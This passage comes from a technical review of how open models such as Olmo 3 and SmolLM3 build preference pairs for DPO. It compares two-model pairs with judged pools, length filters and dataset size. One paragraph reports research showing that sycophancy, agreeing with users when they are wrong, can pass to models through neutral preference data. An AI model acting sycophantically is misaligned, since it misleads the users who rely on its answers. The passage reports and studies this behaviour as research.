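| The same, with weak models required | 56.3 | 71.6 | 50.4 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 53.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 57.6 | 79.1 | 49.5 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
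| Both kinds of pair | 60.4 | 80.0 | 66.9 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

The two changes added 2.0 points on average, almost entirely by making the rejected response worse. Pan and colleagues also gained a little from worse rejected responses. The result is also consistent with the work of Xiao and colleagues, who warn about very wide margins but recommend rejecting the worst of five responses, which is close to Ai2's worst of four.

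Ai2 concludes that the two kinds of pair complement each other, and the final dataset contains both. Combining them raised the average score by 2.8 points over the Qwen pairs alone, but about two thirds of that gain came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose by 17 points. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was about 1 point.

The pool for the judged pairs contained about 20 models, including older OLMo 2 models but no Olmo 3 checkpoint, so Ai2 had dropped the on-policy samples it used for OLMo 2. Ai2 doesn't report testing this change, so the results don't show whether adding on-policy samples back would have helped.

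Ai2 filtered preference pairs on one superficial difference, response length. Larger models and LLM judges both tend to favour long answers, and in a fifth of the unfiltered pairs the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn conversations, Ai2 kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. The filter lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the model did better after reinforcement learning, perhaps because shorter answers left more room within the length limit.

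More pairs didn't always help. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while one mathematics score was still rising. Ai2 therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune. The peaks fit the theory that DPO on pairs from two distinct sources can overshoot if training runs too long.

### A controlled test of the two-model recipe

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether two models can replace a large pool of models and a judge in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took the prompts from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B and generated new responses with pairs of models from the same family, always treating the larger model's response as the preferred one. One pair was Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the combination used for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3.

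The original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Data from the two-model pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average, even though the larger models wrote good answers.

Curci and colleagues explain this with a formula for how well a superficial feature predicts the label. Suppose the larger model uses the feature in a fraction $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller model in a fraction $p_r$. A classifier that sees only this feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

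$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model writes headings in 70% of its answers and the other in 30%, headings alone identify the chosen response 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this bias. In a judged pool, a model that often uses headings sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so the bias mostly cancels unless better models also write more headings. Consistent with this, policies reached larger implicit margins on the two-model data while learning less from it. Drawing responses from more models reduced the problem for most policies, even without a judge.

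The original data may also have had an advantage because, according to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Ai2 built those pairs on-policy for its own supervised model, the policy that gained 4.8 points. But on-policy consistency can't be the whole explanation, because the original data also improved the average score of all six models from other developers that Curci and colleagues trained. Only one of the six, Mistral-7B-Instruct, is on Ai2's list of outside sources for OLMo 2. Pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B made half of the six worse and helped the others far less, if at all.

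These results agree with Ai2's on IFEval but differ on mathematics. Two-model data did badly on IFEval in both studies. In Curci and colleagues' test, the original data raised the score by 7.8 points and the two-model data lowered it by 0.3. In Ai2's, the OLMo 2 data raised it by 1.3 points and the Qwen pairs lowered it by 4.6, though adding judged pairs recovered most of that loss. In mathematics, the Qwen pairs raised the MATH score of Ai2's 7B model by 14 points, while two-model data slightly lowered the score of Curci and colleagues' 1B model. The 1B model initially solved only 15% of such problems, so it may have been too weak to learn from the difference in reasoning.

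A dataset can also pass on traits that its developers did not intend to teach. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this for sycophancy, agreeing with users even when they are wrong, in tests that include Olmo 3's published preference data. DPO amplifies any difference between the chosen and rejected sources, so a small difference in how readily two models agree with users could make the trained model more sycophantic, even when no pair is about agreement.

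### Recipes from 2026

Open releases in 2026 have not settled on one approach. For Dicta-LM 3.0, GPT-4o compared the policy's own response with the original preferred response and decided which should win. The model also sometimes switched language after reading a long search result, so its developers sampled responses with an extra instruction to answer in Hebrew or English, then removed the instruction from the training pair. These responses are less on-policy than ordinary samples, like the hinted answers in Reflective Preference Optimization.

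*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes over 100,000 preference pairs for a small language model. For writing tasks, the developers scored sampled responses with their own reward model. For safety, they compared chosen refusals from people with those from the supervised model, given a system prompt telling it to refuse, and adopted the model's. This fits the results of *More is Less*, in which a policy was safest when it had generated both responses in each pair.

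*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project on tutoring for African languages, built its preference pairs from outside models of widely different ability. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the chosen responses, and small Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models wrote the rejected ones. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate published preference dataset for each of two model sizes. This may mean that the responses were sampled on-policy, which would require separate datasets, but developers can have other reasons for making them.

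### How much a recipe can prove

A recipe shows that a developer found a combination good enough to release, but seldom which part was responsible. Hugging Face, for example, adopted a new loss and a new source of pairs in the same stage. Even Ai2's detailed ablations contain results that are hard to explain. When Ai2 removed the safety prompts from a development dataset, a coding score fell from 68.5% to 51.0%, but removing the code prompts lowered it only to 65.9%. Given such large swings, a difference of 1 or 2 points between single runs is weak evidence about the preference margin.

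The best choice for one stage may also be wrong for the whole pipeline. Geng and Lambert recall a supervised model that scored lower than another but became much better after DPO. Preference training lowered Olmo 3 Think 32B's IFEval score from 83.9% to 80.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.0%. A developer can accept such a loss if a later stage will reverse it, but most controlled experiments stop after DPO and so don't measure any later recovery.

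Practical constraints also affect the choice of responses. The Dicta-LM developers skipped DPO for their reasoning models because they could not find enough varied models with the same reasoning style. Training on other models' text can also make a model misidentify itself. Geng and Lambert mention development models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, and Ai2 filtered the chosen responses for such claims. Ai2 also removed examples with non-commercial or unclear licences from its supervised data.

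The agreement between SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because Ai2 cites SmolLM3 as a precedent, both projects used the same two Qwen models, and SmolLM3 used Ai2's Tülu 3 data for its direct answers. Developers of closed models publish little about their preference data, so it is unclear whether the most capable models are trained similarly.
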